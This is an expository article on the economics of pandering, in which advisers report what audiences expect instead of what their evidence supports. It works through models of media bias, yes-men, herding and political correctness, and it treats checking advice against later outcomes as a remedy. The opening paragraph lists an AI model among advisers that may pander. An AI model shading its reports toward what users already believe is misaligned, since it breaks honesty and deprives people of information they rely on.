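# Checking advice against outcomes as a remedy for pandering

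## Why advisers say what their audience expects

In the economics of advice, pandering means reporting something other than what the adviser's own evidence supports because the audience will think better of the adviser for it. The adviser may be an expert, a newspaper, a forecaster or an AI model. Economists have modeled pandering formally since around 1990, and a remedy that recurs in their work is to let the audience find out afterwards whether the advice was right.

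A newspaper can lose standing by printing a story it has good evidence for, even among perfectly rational readers who want only the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows this with the example of a newspaper whose science desk has good evidence that a laboratory has achieved cold fusion, the fusing of atomic nuclei at roughly room temperature.

As an invented example, suppose readers think any claim of this kind has a 1 in 20 chance of being true. They also think the paper is equally likely to be well informed, with evidence that always points to the truth, or ordinary, with evidence that points the right way 97 times in 100. Out of 2,000 such claims, 100 would be true. If both kinds of paper printed what they found, a well-informed paper would report 100 successes and an ordinary paper would report 154, of which 97 would be real and 57 false. A report of success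 is therefore more likely to come from an ordinary paper, and a reader who sees one should lower the chance that the paper is well informed from 50 percent to about 39 percent. A report of a failed experiment would instead raise that chance from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

The same reader's belief in cold fusion meanwhile jumps from 5 percent to about 78 percent, but her opinion of the paper that reported it falls. If the editors of an ordinary paper also start at 5 percent, their evidence should raise their belief to about 63 percent. That makes the result worth printing, but the likely fall in readers' opinion of the paper gives the editors a reason to report the opposite.

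### The terms, in the same case

The science desk's evidence is the newspaper's signal, which is private and usually imperfect. The readers' one chance in 20 is their prior, the belief they hold before they hear the advice. The headline is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) define in *Cheap Talk* as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. "Cold fusion achieved" costs no more to print than "Cold fusion fails again", and neither headline proves its own claim. The editors gain or lose from a headline only through how readers interpret it.

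Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin imagine Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer deciding whether to give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Readers likewise learn nothing from a newspaper's claims about its own quality, since every paper wants to be thought well informed. They have to judge the paper by comparing what it reports with what they already believe.

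The figures above assume that readers expect honest reporting, and they would be foolish to go on expecting it if ordinary papers had a reason to hide surprising results. Suppose ordinary papers hid all of them. Then only a well-informed paper would ever announce cold fusion, an announcement would prove a paper's quality, and every ordinary paper would want to make one. That arrangement would collapse. An equilibrium is an arrangement that holds: the adviser's way of reporting and the audience's way of reading reports are each the best response to the other. When nobody will ever check the cold-fusion story, the most informative equilibrium lies in between, with ordinary papers burying some of their surprising evidence and printing the rest. (There is always a bleaker one, which economists call babbling, where the adviser talks at random and the audience ignores the talk.)

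A newspaper that buries news to match what its readers expect is pandering, even if it prints nothing false. Editors can omit a fact, cast doubt on a source or choose a colder word. Gentzkow and Shapiro treat all of these alike, because what matters is the impression the story leaves about the truth. In their model, pandering deprives readers of information they would have paid for, and it can leave the papers worse off too.

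### Two reputations

The newspaper in the cold-fusion example is protecting its reputation for accuracy, which is the audience's belief that an adviser has good information. News firms appear to value this reputation highly. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that the president of NBC News estimated that covering the war in Afghanistan would cost each network about a million dollars a week, a tenth of its weekly spending. Networks would have little reason to spend that much if viewers did not care about facts.

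Other advisers worry more about a reputation for impartiality, the audience's belief that the adviser has no hidden preference for one decision. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a social scientist advising a policy maker on race-based affirmative action. She is not racist but thinks the policy is a poor way to address racism. A racist would also oppose the policy, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist. If this worries her enough, she recommends the policy whatever she believes, and the policy maker learns nothing from her recommendation. Even a scientist who cares only about good policy has reason to protect her reputation, because a policy maker who suspects her of racism will discount her advice on the next question.

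An adviser who wants to look both well informed and impartial can face conflicting incentives. Agreeing with what the audience already believes makes her look well informed, but to look impartial she has to avoid saying what a biased adviser would say. The incentive to look impartial applies even when the audience has no opinion, as with Morris's policy maker, who starts out thinking both answers equally likely. Suppose regulators suspect a consultant of favouring drug companies, and she is reviewing a drug that everyone expects to work. She should endorse the drug if she wants to look well informed, but find fault with it if she wants to look impartial.

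CBS News wanted to be known both for good information and for having no hidden preferences. In September 2004 its anchor Dan Rather reported new evidence that President Bush's family had used its influence to get him into the Texas Air National Guard. When it emerged that the documents behind the story might be fabrications, the network's president, Andrew Heyward, apologised and said that millions counted on CBS for "fair, accurate, reliable, and independent reporting". Accuracy and reliability depend on good information, while fairness and independence concern hidden preferences. A network can lose one of these reputations and keep the other.

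### What pandering is not

The CBS story is also an example of honest error if Rather and his producers believed the documents. In that case, they reported what their evidence seemed to support and were not pandering, just as a doctor who misreads a scan is not pandering.

Lying for gain also differs from pandering. One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser who may be recommending a risky asset because he wants to sell off his surplus stock of it. He profits only if the investor buys, so he would have no reason to lie to someone who couldn't. A panderer wants the audience's esteem and may not care what it does with the advice. Esteem often leads to money later, so the distinction lies in how the adviser gains.

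In practice, pandering is hardest to distinguish from telling people what they enjoy hearing. In *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), readers have a taste for news that confirms their beliefs, and newspapers supply it. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers have no such taste, but the two kinds of reader look alike from outside. In a survey Gentzkow and Shapiro report, nearly 30 percent of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News told them, against fewer than 15 percent of liberals; for National Public Radio the pattern was reversed. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the findings matched their own views. A rational reader judging an unfamiliar source would respond in the same way, as the cold-fusion numbers show, so ratings like these cannot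 settle which motive is at work, although psychologists often cite the experiment as proof of a taste for confirmation. The two accounts do differ on competition, which Mullainathan and Shleifer expect to tie reports more closely to readers' beliefs and Gentzkow and Shapiro expect to loosen the tie.

Pandering has a second technical sense. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) use the word to describe an agent who steers a principal towards better-looking projects because he fears she will otherwise choose no project at all. The agent wants a project approved, and his reputation plays no part.

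### Yes men and herds

The idea entered economics through the study of managers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may copy one another's investments and ignore their private information. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, applied the idea to workers and their supervisors. If a firm can judge a worker's findings only against her supervisor's opinion, rewarding agreement encourages effort but also teaches her to report whatever she thinks the supervisor believes. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In Brandenburger and Polak's (1996)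 model, which is the closest to the cold-fusion case, a manager who cares about today's share price makes the decision that shareholders already favour, even when he has private information that it is wrong.

Herding can arise even when everyone learns the outcome. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes two managers who decide in turn on the same investment. Each may be able or not, and neither the managers nor their employer knows which. Able managers see the same informative signal, while the others see noise. The employer later observes the return, whether or not anyone invested, and revises his opinion of both managers. The second manager has a reason to copy the first because, if both are wrong, the employer can blame bad luck, since a shared signal can mislead able managers together, whereas she would have no such excuse if she dissented and was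 wrong.

Scharfstein and Stein thought the result depended on this tendency of able managers to err together. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it does not, except in a special case. Suppose everyone gives the investment a 55 percent chance of success and each manager's signal is right 70 percent of the time. The first manager sees a good signal and invests, which raises the chance to 74 percent. The second sees a bad signal, which brings it back to 55. Success is still more likely than failure, so she protects her reputation by investing. She would have done the same with a good signal, so no one learns which signal she saw. If success earns one dollar and failure loses two, her employer should expect to lose 35 cents.

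### The remedy as an argument

Economists call this remedy ex post verification. After receiving advice, the audience learns what was true and can compare the two. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that a newspaper that shades its reports towards readers' beliefs then risks being found out and losing its reputation. They expect less slant in forecasts of weather, sports results and stock returns, where the outcome is soon known, and more in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy. Verification can also reward bold advisers. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a summary of their work for general readers, points out that a surprising report raises confidence in its source if it proves true.

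Spelled out, the case for the remedy rests on five premises.

1. The audience judges the adviser on accuracy. Readers ask whether the paper has good information and do not wonder whose side it is on.
2. The audience observes the outcome. Other laboratories repeat the cold-fusion experiment and readers hear what happened.
3. The audience observes it in time, before settling its opinion of the adviser. The laboratories report before readers decide whether to renew their subscriptions.
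4. The advice does not decide whether the audience observes the outcome. The laboratories repeat the experiment whichever headline the paper ran.
5. The check measures what the audience wants. Readers wanted to know whether the apparatus produces fusion, and the laboratories test for that.

If all five hold, an adviser who cares about her standing should report what her evidence supports. For example, a well-informed newspaper would have got the story right, so an ordinary newspaper that withholds a true result reveals that it is not well informed, while one that prints the result looks like a well-informed one.

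The argument assumes that the adviser's evidence is strong enough to change her own best guess. The editors whose evidence is right 97 times in 100 think cold fusion is more likely than not, so the prospect of a check gives them a reason to print. If their evidence were right only 90 times in 100, they would put the chance of cold fusion at about 32 percent. A check would then encourage them to report a failure, for the same reason that the second manager followed the first.

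## How the chance of being checked reduces pandering

Editors have a reason to print what their evidence supports when they know readers will learn the truth, and to shade it when they know readers never will. For most stories, the chance that readers will learn the truth is somewhere in between. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that pandering stops altogether once that chance exceeds some threshold short of certainty.

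### The set-up

Suppose a newspaper is investigating whether a governor took a bribe. This example is invented, but it has the same structure as their model. Readers' prior probability that she is innocent is θ, which is at least one half. With probability λ, the newspaper is well informed, meaning that it learns the truth and prints it. Otherwise it is an ordinary newspaper, which receives a signal that is right with probability π and can report that she is innocent or guilty whatever the signal.

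The newspaper receives its signal and prints its story. Readers revise their opinion of the governor and act on it, perhaps by voting. Then, with probability μ, they learn the truth. Finally, they form their opinion of the newspaper, which alone determines its future income. An ordinary newspaper therefore prints whichever story it expects to give it the higher standing, meaning readers' belief that it is well informed.

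In their main model, Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that well-informed newspapers are honest. In a supplement, they let those newspapers choose what to report as well, and the same equilibrium still exists. There are other equilibria, but they are either unstable under small changes in behaviour or ones in which every newspaper prints the same story regardless of what it knows, so readers learn nothing.

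The supplement also replaces the yes-or-no signal with evidence of varying strength, which is closer to the many facts a real newsroom may have. An ordinary newspaper then reports that the governor is guilty only if the evidence passes a threshold. That threshold is higher when readers are surer of the governor's innocence and lower when a check is more likely.

### When nobody checks

If μ is zero, readers can judge the paper only by which story it printed, and in equilibrium both stories must give it the same reputation. As in the cold-fusion case, if the expected story improved a paper's reputation more, every ordinary paper would print it, and printing the surprising story would then prove a paper's quality.

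The two stories earn the same standing only if ordinary papers print each of them exactly as often as well-informed papers do. A well-informed paper prints "innocent" with probability θ, since by the readers' reckoning that is how often it is true. An honest ordinary paper would print it with probability θπ + (1−θ)(1−π), which is lower, because its mistakes turn more innocent governors into guilty ones than the reverse. The shortfall is (2θ−1)(1−π). To make it up, the paper has to print "innocent" on some of the occasions when its signal points to guilt, and such signals arrive with probability θ(1−π) + (1−θ)π. Dividing the shortfall by that probability gives the share of surprising signals that an ordinary paper misreports:

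(2θ−1)(1−π) / [θ(1−π) + (1−θ)π]

For example, if θ is 0.6 and π is 0.7, 600 of 1,000 such governors would be innocent, and a well-informed paper would print 600 stories of innocence. An ordinary paper would receive 540 signals of innocence (420 correct and 120 mistaken) and 460 of guilt. To match that number of stories, it would have to misreport 60 of the 460 signals of guilt, or about 13 percent.

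The same formula applied to the cold-fusion case gives 35 percent. Ordinary papers there would receive 154 signals of success in 2,000 and bury 54 of them, leaving 100, the number a well-informed paper would report. Their evidence was right 97 percent of the time, compared with the 70 percent assumed here. Better evidence reduces misreporting, but readers in that case were 95 percent sure of failure, which increased misreporting by more.

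The formula does not include λ, the share of well-informed papers. A paper's reputation is the chance, in readers' minds, that it is well informed. Even when readers think that chance is remote, the paper shades its reports just as often to protect it.

Other patterns of misreporting, including the babbling mentioned earlier, would produce the same frequencies. Gentzkow and Shapiro choose the most informative pattern because the equilibrium is unique once μ is even slightly above zero, and that equilibrium approaches this pattern as μ shrinks towards zero.

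Pandering may hurt the newspaper itself. Honest reports are worth more to readers, who would pay more for them now. Honesty would also help readers tell ordinary papers from well-informed ones, which hurts an ordinary paper later. But when well-informed papers are rare, that later loss is small, and an ordinary paper would come out ahead if someone forced it to be honest. It cannot easily force itself. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) point out in *Media Bias in the Marketplace* that reputation leads to distortion when outlets cannot commit to a reporting policy in advance. An editor may sincerely promise to print whatever the desk finds and still be tempted to pander when it finds evidence of a bribe.

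### When a check is certain

Now let μ equal one. A well-informed paper is never wrong, so readers know that a paper whose story turns out false is ordinary, and its standing falls to zero. A paper's standing rises if its story matches the truth. Suppose λ is 0.3 and ordinary papers are honest. Out of 1,000 papers, all 300 well-informed ones will match the truth, as will 490 of the 700 ordinary ones. A paper whose story matches therefore has a standing of 300/790, or about 38 percent, up from 30 percent.

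An ordinary paper maximizes its chance of a match by printing the state it thinks more likely after seeing its signal. This is the state the signal points to, as long as the signal outweighs the paper's own prior. In the model, this means that the editors initially gave innocence a probability between 1−π and π. A later section deals with advisers whose evidence is too weak to outweigh their priors.

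The argument so far assumes that correct stories of innocence and guilt earn a paper the same standing. Without equal rewards, editors would not always follow their best guess, and the rewards depend on what readers expect. If a correct story of innocence earned more, ordinary papers would be tempted to report innocence even when their best guess was guilt. They would then be right about innocent governors more often than about guilty ones, so readers would treat a correct story of innocence as weaker evidence of quality, and it would earn less. Only honest reporting with equal rewards avoids this contradiction.

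### How likely the check has to be

For any μ in between, the paper's incentive is a weighted average of the two cases. With probability 1−μ no check comes, and shading a surprising signal towards the readers' prior gains some standing. Call this gain G. With probability μ the check comes, and shading costs standing on average, because the paper has printed the story it thinks less likely to be true. Call this cost C. Shading does not pay so long as μC is at least (1−μ)G, so honest reporting is the equilibrium whenever μ is at or above

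μ* = G / (G + C)

G and C are both positive, so the threshold μ* lies strictly between zero and one.

In the bribery example, θ is still 0.6, π is 0.7 and λ is 0.3. We assume that the paper values every point of standing equally and that readers expect honesty. Of 1,000 stories, well-informed papers print 180 of innocence and 120 of guilt, and ordinary papers print 378 of innocence and 322 of guilt. With no check, a paper's standing is 180/558, or 32.26 percent, after a story of innocence and 120/442, or 27.15 percent, after a story of guilt. G is the difference, 5.11 points.

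An editor of an ordinary paper who thought guilt and innocence equally likely, and now holds evidence of guilt, believes the governor is guilty with probability 0.7. If the check comes, her paper's standing will be 37.97 percent if it printed the correct verdict and zero otherwise. Her expected standing is therefore 26.58 percent if she prints "guilty" and 11.39 percent if she prints "innocent". C is the difference, 15.19 points, and μ* is 5.11 / (5.11 + 15.19), or about 0.25, so a one in four chance that readers will learn the truth is enough to make this paper report honestly.

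If the editor instead shares her readers' prior that the governor is 60 percent likely to be innocent, evidence of guilt raises her estimate of the probability of guilt to only 280/460, or 61 percent. She is then less sure that an honest story will survive a check, so C falls to about 8.3 points and μ* rises to 0.38.

| Readers' prior | Paper's own prior | Gain from shading if unchecked (G), points | Cost of shading if checked (C), points | Threshold μ* |
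|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 15.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 7.8 | 15.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 0.64 |

The threshold rises when readers are more confident, because a surprising story then hurts the paper more if no check comes. It rises much more steeply if the editors share their readers' confidence. As the shared prior approaches 0.7, the accuracy of the signal, the editor's best guess approaches even odds of being right, so C approaches zero and the threshold approaches one. Checking therefore works best on advisers who start out less convinced than their audience, and editors who think like their readers need a much higher chance of being checked. For the cold-fusion editors, who began at the same 5 percent as their readers, the threshold is about 0.46.

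Below the threshold, the check reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. In the first row of the table, misreporting falls from 13 percent of surprising signals with no check to about 8 percent when μ is 0.1 and about 3 percent when μ is 0.2. Readers know that ordinary papers suppress some stories of guilt, so they give extra credit to a paper that prints one and turns out to be right. When μ is close to zero, a paper that correctly reports guilt has a standing of about 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for one that correctly reports innocence.

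All of these thresholds depend on the assumption that every point of standing is worth the same. A newspaper that would lose most of its readers after one exposed error would lose more from a check, so its threshold would be lower. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that some threshold below one exists for any payoff that rises smoothly with standing, but they do not estimate it for a real outlet, so the figure of one in four only illustrates the mechanism.

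### Rivals as a source of checks

The model so far takes μ as given. Readers might learn the truth about the governor from a trial, from friends or from a rival newspaper, and Gentzkow and Shapiro examine the rival most closely. In their version one paper has the scoop. The others read its story, learn the truth for certain and publish reports of their own. Readers have already acted on the first story by then, but they may still look at a rival's report before they settle their opinion of the first paper. The chance of a check becomes

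μ = outside chance + (1 − outside chance) × chance that a reader sees a rival's report

and the last term grows with the number of rivals. In the bribery example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the truth comes out by some other route. The threshold of 0.25 is then within reach once about 17 percent of readers see a rival's report. With enough rivals, shading stops.

The rivals want to please readers too, but they have more reason than the first paper to be honest because they know the truth. A paper that is certain the governor is guilty gains nothing from a check if it denies the guilt, so even a small chance of exposure by independent evidence keeps it honest. That chance is still necessary, because in this model rivals can strengthen the effect of independent evidence but do not replace it.

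The assumption that rivals learn the truth for certain is strong. A rival with evidence as weak as the first paper's would be tempted to slant its reporting in the same direction. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, add that there is no good reason to equate the number of firms with the number of independent sources. For example, if ten papers reprint the same wire story, readers still have only one report to compare with the truth.

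Rivals may also want to hurt the first paper. If they cannot prove what they say, this gives them a motive to lie, and readers learn less from their reports. If they can prove it but only at some expense, their hostility makes the check more effective, because they will not spend money confirming a correct story but may well spend it exposing a false one.

Competition can also put pressure on newspapers that have a different motive for slant, as in the Crédit Mobilier affair of the 1870s, which Gentzkow and Shapiro retell. The New York Sun reported that congressmen, most of them Republicans, had taken bribes. Republican papers at first called the story slander and left out many of the facts, but in time they printed as many of the key facts as the Democratic papers and admitted how serious the bribery was. Even people who read only Republican papers eventually learned the truth. The editors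 presumably saw that some readers would learn it elsewhere. That motive is an inference, and the papers were serving a party as well as guarding their reputations, but they faced the kind of pressure the model describes.

Rival news outlets can expose omissions as well as errors. A reader with only one newspaper cannot tell whether nothing happened or the newsroom missed or withheld the story. In 2004 CBS held back photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It broadcast them after learning that the reporter Seymour Hersh was about to publish the story in the *New Yorker*. CBS had been yielding to the government rather than to its viewers' beliefs, but a rival's forthcoming story still gave it a reason to broadcast.

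### One owner, no check

Additional outlets do not help if one company owns them all. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the outlets in a group are either all well informed or all ordinary, so readers form a single opinion of the owner. Suppose the group's newspaper has cleared the governor, and its television station then learns that she took the bribe. Two well-informed outlets would never disagree, so if the station contradicts the newspaper, readers learn that the whole group is ordinary and its reputation falls to zero. If the station repeats the newspaper's story, the group keeps some of its reputation as long as the truth does not come out elsewhere. The station therefore repeats the story whatever it knows.

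Readers who understand this learn nothing from the confirmation, so μ stays equal to the chance of a check from outside the group, however many outlets the group adds. If that chance is 10 percent, a group of twenty outlets misreports about 8 percent of its surprising signals, the same share as a single outlet, while independent competitors could reduce it to zero.

Gentzkow and Shapiro offer this as an argument for limits on media ownership. It depends heavily on the assumption of equal quality. If readers judged the newspaper and the station separately, the station might gain by correcting the newspaper, and the result would depend on how much the owner valued each outlet's reputation. The argument doesn't require the owner to be dishonest or to have political aims, because an owner who cares only about looking accurate still has a reason to keep the group's reports consistent.

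### When readers disagree with one another

So far, all the readers have had the same prior. Suppose instead that half of them support the governor and believe there is a 0.6 probability that she is innocent, while the other half oppose her and believe there is a 0.6 probability that she is guilty. There are two newspapers, and each reader picks the one that seems more useful.

Gentzkow and Shapiro find that the market can then divide, with one newspaper serving the governor's supporters by burying some evidence of guilt and another serving the opponents by burying some evidence of innocence. Neither group wants slant for its own sake. With no check and a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, a supporter expects to judge the governor correctly 68.7 percent of the time if she relies on an ordinary paper slanted her way, and 66.1 percent if it is slanted against her. An honest paper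 would give her 70 percent, but when both papers slant, she is right, given her beliefs, to prefer the one slanted her way.

The same readers can also support honest reporting. When a newspaper read equally by both groups clears the governor, its reputation rises among her supporters and falls among her opponents. When it accuses her, the reverse happens, so its average reputation across the whole audience is the same whichever story it prints. Without a check, the newspaper therefore has no reason to prefer either story, and any chance of a check, however small, gives it a reason to report the truth. Two honest newspapers can split the readers of both groups evenly, or one honest newspaper can attract every reader while the other slants its reports and has none.

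A mixed audience thus achieves much of the reduction in slant that a high chance of being checked (μ) achieves elsewhere. The model doesn't predict which outcome a real market will settle on unless μ is high. The market can divide only if papers would slant their reports for a like-minded audience, and none would when μ is above the threshold μ*.

Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what people read on an experimental news platform. Of every 100 articles that the average partisan opened when the source was visible, 36 came from politically sympathetic outlets, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from adversarial ones. An outlet with readers this mixed would have little to gain from slanting its reports. However, opening an article on a platform that supplies all sides is a weaker commitment than choosing a newspaper or a channel.

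### If readers simply like to be agreed with

The argument for checking depends on readers punishing a newspaper for being wrong. Mullainathan and Shleifer instead assume that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, so checking has no effect in their model.

Their readers dislike two things: a story that departs from the data and a story that contradicts what they believe. A single newspaper facing readers who all hold the same belief makes the most money by compromising between the two, and prints

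n = [φ/(χ+φ)] b + [χ/(χ+φ)] d

Here d is the figure in the data, b is what readers believe, and n is the impression the story leaves. φ is the dislike of contradiction, and χ is the dislike of slant. If readers believe unemployment is 5 percent, the figure in the data is 6 percent, and the two dislikes are equally strong, the story will leave an impression of 5.5 percent.

The formula does not include the probability of a check. Readers in this model know the newspaper's slanting policy before they buy, and they buy because they like the slanted reporting. When the true figure comes out, they learn nothing new about the newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly argue that if viewers watch a left-wing outlet because it ignores corruption among Democrats, the outlet will not lose them when a rival exposes the omission.

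Competition does not reduce slant either. Two newspapers with like-minded readers slant as much as one would, but charge less. Where readers disagree, the newspapers slant in different directions and become more extreme than their most extreme readers, because similar newspapers would have to compete on price. A conscientious reader can offset one slant against the other by reading both, but few people do.

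Both accounts predict a divided market, so finding one is poor evidence for either. Their predictions differ when the truth becomes easier to learn. Slant should shrink if outlets slant to look accurate, but stay if they slant to please. This is why Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for subjects such as sport, where fans have strong loyalties and the result is known within hours.

Gentzkow and colleagues describe another reason to prefer a like-minded source, which applies even to people who have no taste for agreement and no doubts about quality. A newspaper that endorses a candidate has to reduce a lot of evidence to one name. A voter who leans right wants it to endorse the left-wing candidate only when the case is overwhelming, because she would apply the same rule if she had time to read everything. She therefore delegates her decision to a newspaper that shares her standards. Checking would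 not change such a newspaper's endorsements, and there is no reason to want it to, because the newspaper has distorted nothing.

An experiment with American voters suggests that they care about accuracy but also prefer news that favors their side. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) led people to believe that an outlet was biased to the left, biased to the right or unbiased, then measured demand for a newsletter of its articles. Right-wing voters wanted the newsletter much less if they thought the outlet was biased to the left, but no less if they thought it was biased to the right. Left-wing voters showed the opposite pattern.

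Readers who cared only about accuracy should have turned away from both kinds of bias. These readers still wanted the friendly outlet's news even though they believed it was biased, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people choose like-minded sources only because they mistake them for accurate ones. Exposing such an outlet's bias would do little to reduce demand from its own side. But readers who wanted only confirmation should have preferred friendly bias to no bias, and the pattern shows no sign of that. Some concern for accuracy seems to offset the pleasure of agreement, and a check can influence demand through that concern.

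Even readers who care only about accuracy have to recognise the truth when it arrives, and the model assumes that they do. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2021) studies people who judge sources by comparing the sources' reports with conclusions from their own reasoning or experience. Small biases in that reasoning can grow into large differences in whom people trust. Their disagreements can be about as large when they hear from diverse sources as when they hear only from their own side. If readers judge a rival's correction by the same belief that their newspaper was pandering to, the correction does little to discipline the newspaper.

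## Why being right does not clear an adviser suspected of bias

Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers protect a reputation for accuracy, whereas the adviser in Morris's model protects a reputation for impartiality. Her audience knows exactly how accurate her evidence is, but not what she wants. Everyone learns the truth after every decision, so the verification probability μ is one, yet she may still pander.

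### A check after every decision

In one of Morris's applications, an official sets the level of a policy that benefits a special interest, such as a subsidy to an industry. The subsidy is equally likely to be worthwhile (state 1) or wasteful (state 0), and the official has no evidence of his own. His adviser has a signal that is right with probability π. With probability λ she is good and wants what the official wants. Otherwise she is bad and wants a larger subsidy in either state.

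The adviser recommends the subsidy or advises against it. The official then sets its level between zero and one, equal to the probability he now assigns to it being worthwhile. He later learns whether it was worthwhile and revises his opinion of her, and she advises him on a second, unrelated question.

On that last question she no longer has a reason to protect her reputation, so a good adviser reports her signal and a bad one recommends the subsidy whatever her signal is. The more the official trusts an adviser, the more her recommendation influences him, so both kinds want his trust before the second round begins.

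Suppose that in the first round good advisers are honest, while bad advisers recommend the subsidy whenever their signal favours it and with probability ν when it does not. Let λ be 0.5, π be 0.75 and ν be 0.5. The table shows what 800 good and 800 bad advisers would say about a worthwhile subsidy and about a wasteful one.

| Advice | Truth | Good advisers who say this | Bad advisers who say this | Chance that the adviser is good |
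|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Worthwhile | 600 | 700 | 46% |
| For | Wasteful | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| Against | Worthwhile | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Against | Wasteful | 600 | 300 | 67% |

When an adviser recommends a subsidy that proves worthwhile, the official's estimate of the chance that she is a good adviser falls from 50 percent to about 46 percent, even if she read her evidence correctly and reported it honestly. Bad advisers with favourable evidence also recommend the subsidy, and they are right as often as good ones. A few more bad advisers recommend it against their evidence and turn out to be right by luck, so a correct recommendation is slightly more likely to come from a bad adviser. Advising against the subsidy raises the estimate to 67 percent, even if she is wrong, because bad advisers give that advice half as often as good ones whether or not the subsidy is worthwhile.

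Bayes' rule gives the general formulas for her new reputation:

- for the subsidy, and right: λπ / (λπ + (1−λ)[π + (1−π)ν])
- for the subsidy, and wrong: λ(1−π) / (λ(1−π) + (1−λ)[1−π + πν])
- against the subsidy, right or wrong: λ / (λ + (1−λ)(1−ν))

The first is below λ whenever bad advisers sometimes lie and the signal is less than perfect.

Verification does change the size of the loss. If nobody learned the truth, an adviser who made a recommendation would have a standing of 40 percent, since good advisers make 800 of the 2,000 recommendations in the table. An honest adviser with favourable evidence can expect to be right three times in four, so with a check her expected standing is 42 percent. A bad adviser who recommends the subsidy against her evidence can expect only 33 percent. The check therefore lowers the liar's expected standing by seven points and raises the honest adviser's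 by about two. But the honest adviser could have had 67 percent by hiding her evidence, so the check reduces her gain from hiding it only from 27 points to 25.

### Why the penalty persists

Other examples would give different numbers in the same order. Morris's first proposition is that, in every equilibrium in which the official learns anything, bad advisers recommend the subsidy more often than good ones, and a recommendation lowers the adviser's reputation whatever the outcome. If bad advisers recommended it no more often than good ones, a recommendation would not lower their reputation and would bring the larger subsidy they want. They would then always recommend it, which contradicts the assumption.

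Good advisers always report unfavourable evidence honestly but may hide some favourable evidence. When they do, an adviser who wrongly opposes a worthwhile subsidy can gain more trust than one who rightly opposes a wasteful subsidy, because the official would expect that mistake from a good adviser hiding favourable evidence.

Whether the adviser recommends honestly depends on how much the next decision matters to her. In the example, an honest recommendation leads the official to set the subsidy at 0.65, and advice against it leads him to set it at 0.25. Morris measures the harm by the squared distance between the subsidy and the truth. If the adviser wants trust only so that the official will heed her next time, she will stay honest unless the next decision matters to her more than about 26 times as much as this one. That threshold is high, but advisers who also want promotion or another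 contract may reach it more easily, and the proposition holds whatever their reason for caring.

His second proposition is that once a good adviser cares enough about the future, the official learns nothing from the first round. This is surprising, because a stronger wish to stand apart from bad advisers might be expected to make good ones easier to recognise. It would if good advisers always lost the same amount by lying to stand apart, but here the loss depends on whether the official believes the lie.

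As good advisers hide evidence for the subsidy more often, the official gives less weight to advice against it, so hiding the evidence does less damage. Recommending the subsidy also looks more suspicious, so bad advisers do it less often. The two kinds of adviser come to behave almost alike, and a recommendation then hardly harms an adviser's reputation. If the official still responded to recommendations, every bad adviser would go back to recommending the subsidy. The only stable outcome is that he ignores the advice.

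Losing the advice leaves the average subsidy at one half, because the official allows for how advisers behave, but the subsidy he sets no longer depends on their evidence. Morris notes that the advice is certain to be lost only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones, which is when losing it does the least harm.

### Should the official ignore the past?

Morris compares an official who can see an adviser's past advice with one who has the same aims but cannot. Seeing past advice helps the official in two ways. Bad advisers lie less in order to protect their standing (the discipline effect), and the official learns something about who is advising him (the sorting effect). It can also hurt him, because good advisers may hide what they know (the political correctness effect). Any of these effects can outweigh the others, so the official might prefer not to see past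 advice.

In the example, good advisers are honest, so only the two benefits, discipline and sorting, appear. Without memory, bad advisers would always recommend the subsidy, and the official's average squared error would be 0.229. Discipline lowers it to 0.213, while complete honesty would lower it to 0.188. Sorting then reduces the error on the next question by only about a twentieth as much, because one round reveals little about anyone's motives. If reputation mattered so much that the advice became worthless, the official's first-round error would rise to 0.25, the same as with no adviser, and he would learn nothing about his adviser.

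*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) provides experimental evidence of the third effect. It compared the views on sensitive subjects that college students gave in private and in public. Concern for their image made their public statements differ from their private ones, and the public statements carried less information. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a report on the study for Bocconi University, puts the loss at 30 to 50 percent. No later outcome could prove such opinions right or wrong, so the experiment is evidence of the pressure but does not test how checking advice against outcomes would affect it.

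### Where honesty returns

Morris names two conditions under which a check would work, one of which is that the adviser's signal is perfect. If she is never mistaken, the official can treat any mismatch between her advice and the outcome as proof that she is bad, and both good and bad advisers will tell the truth if they care enough about the next round. With an imperfect signal, a bad adviser can pass off a lie as an honest mistake.

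The other condition is that she can prove afterwards what her signal was. The official can then compare her advice with her evidence instead of only with the outcome. Morris therefore limits his argument to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall judgement, which others cannot inspect.

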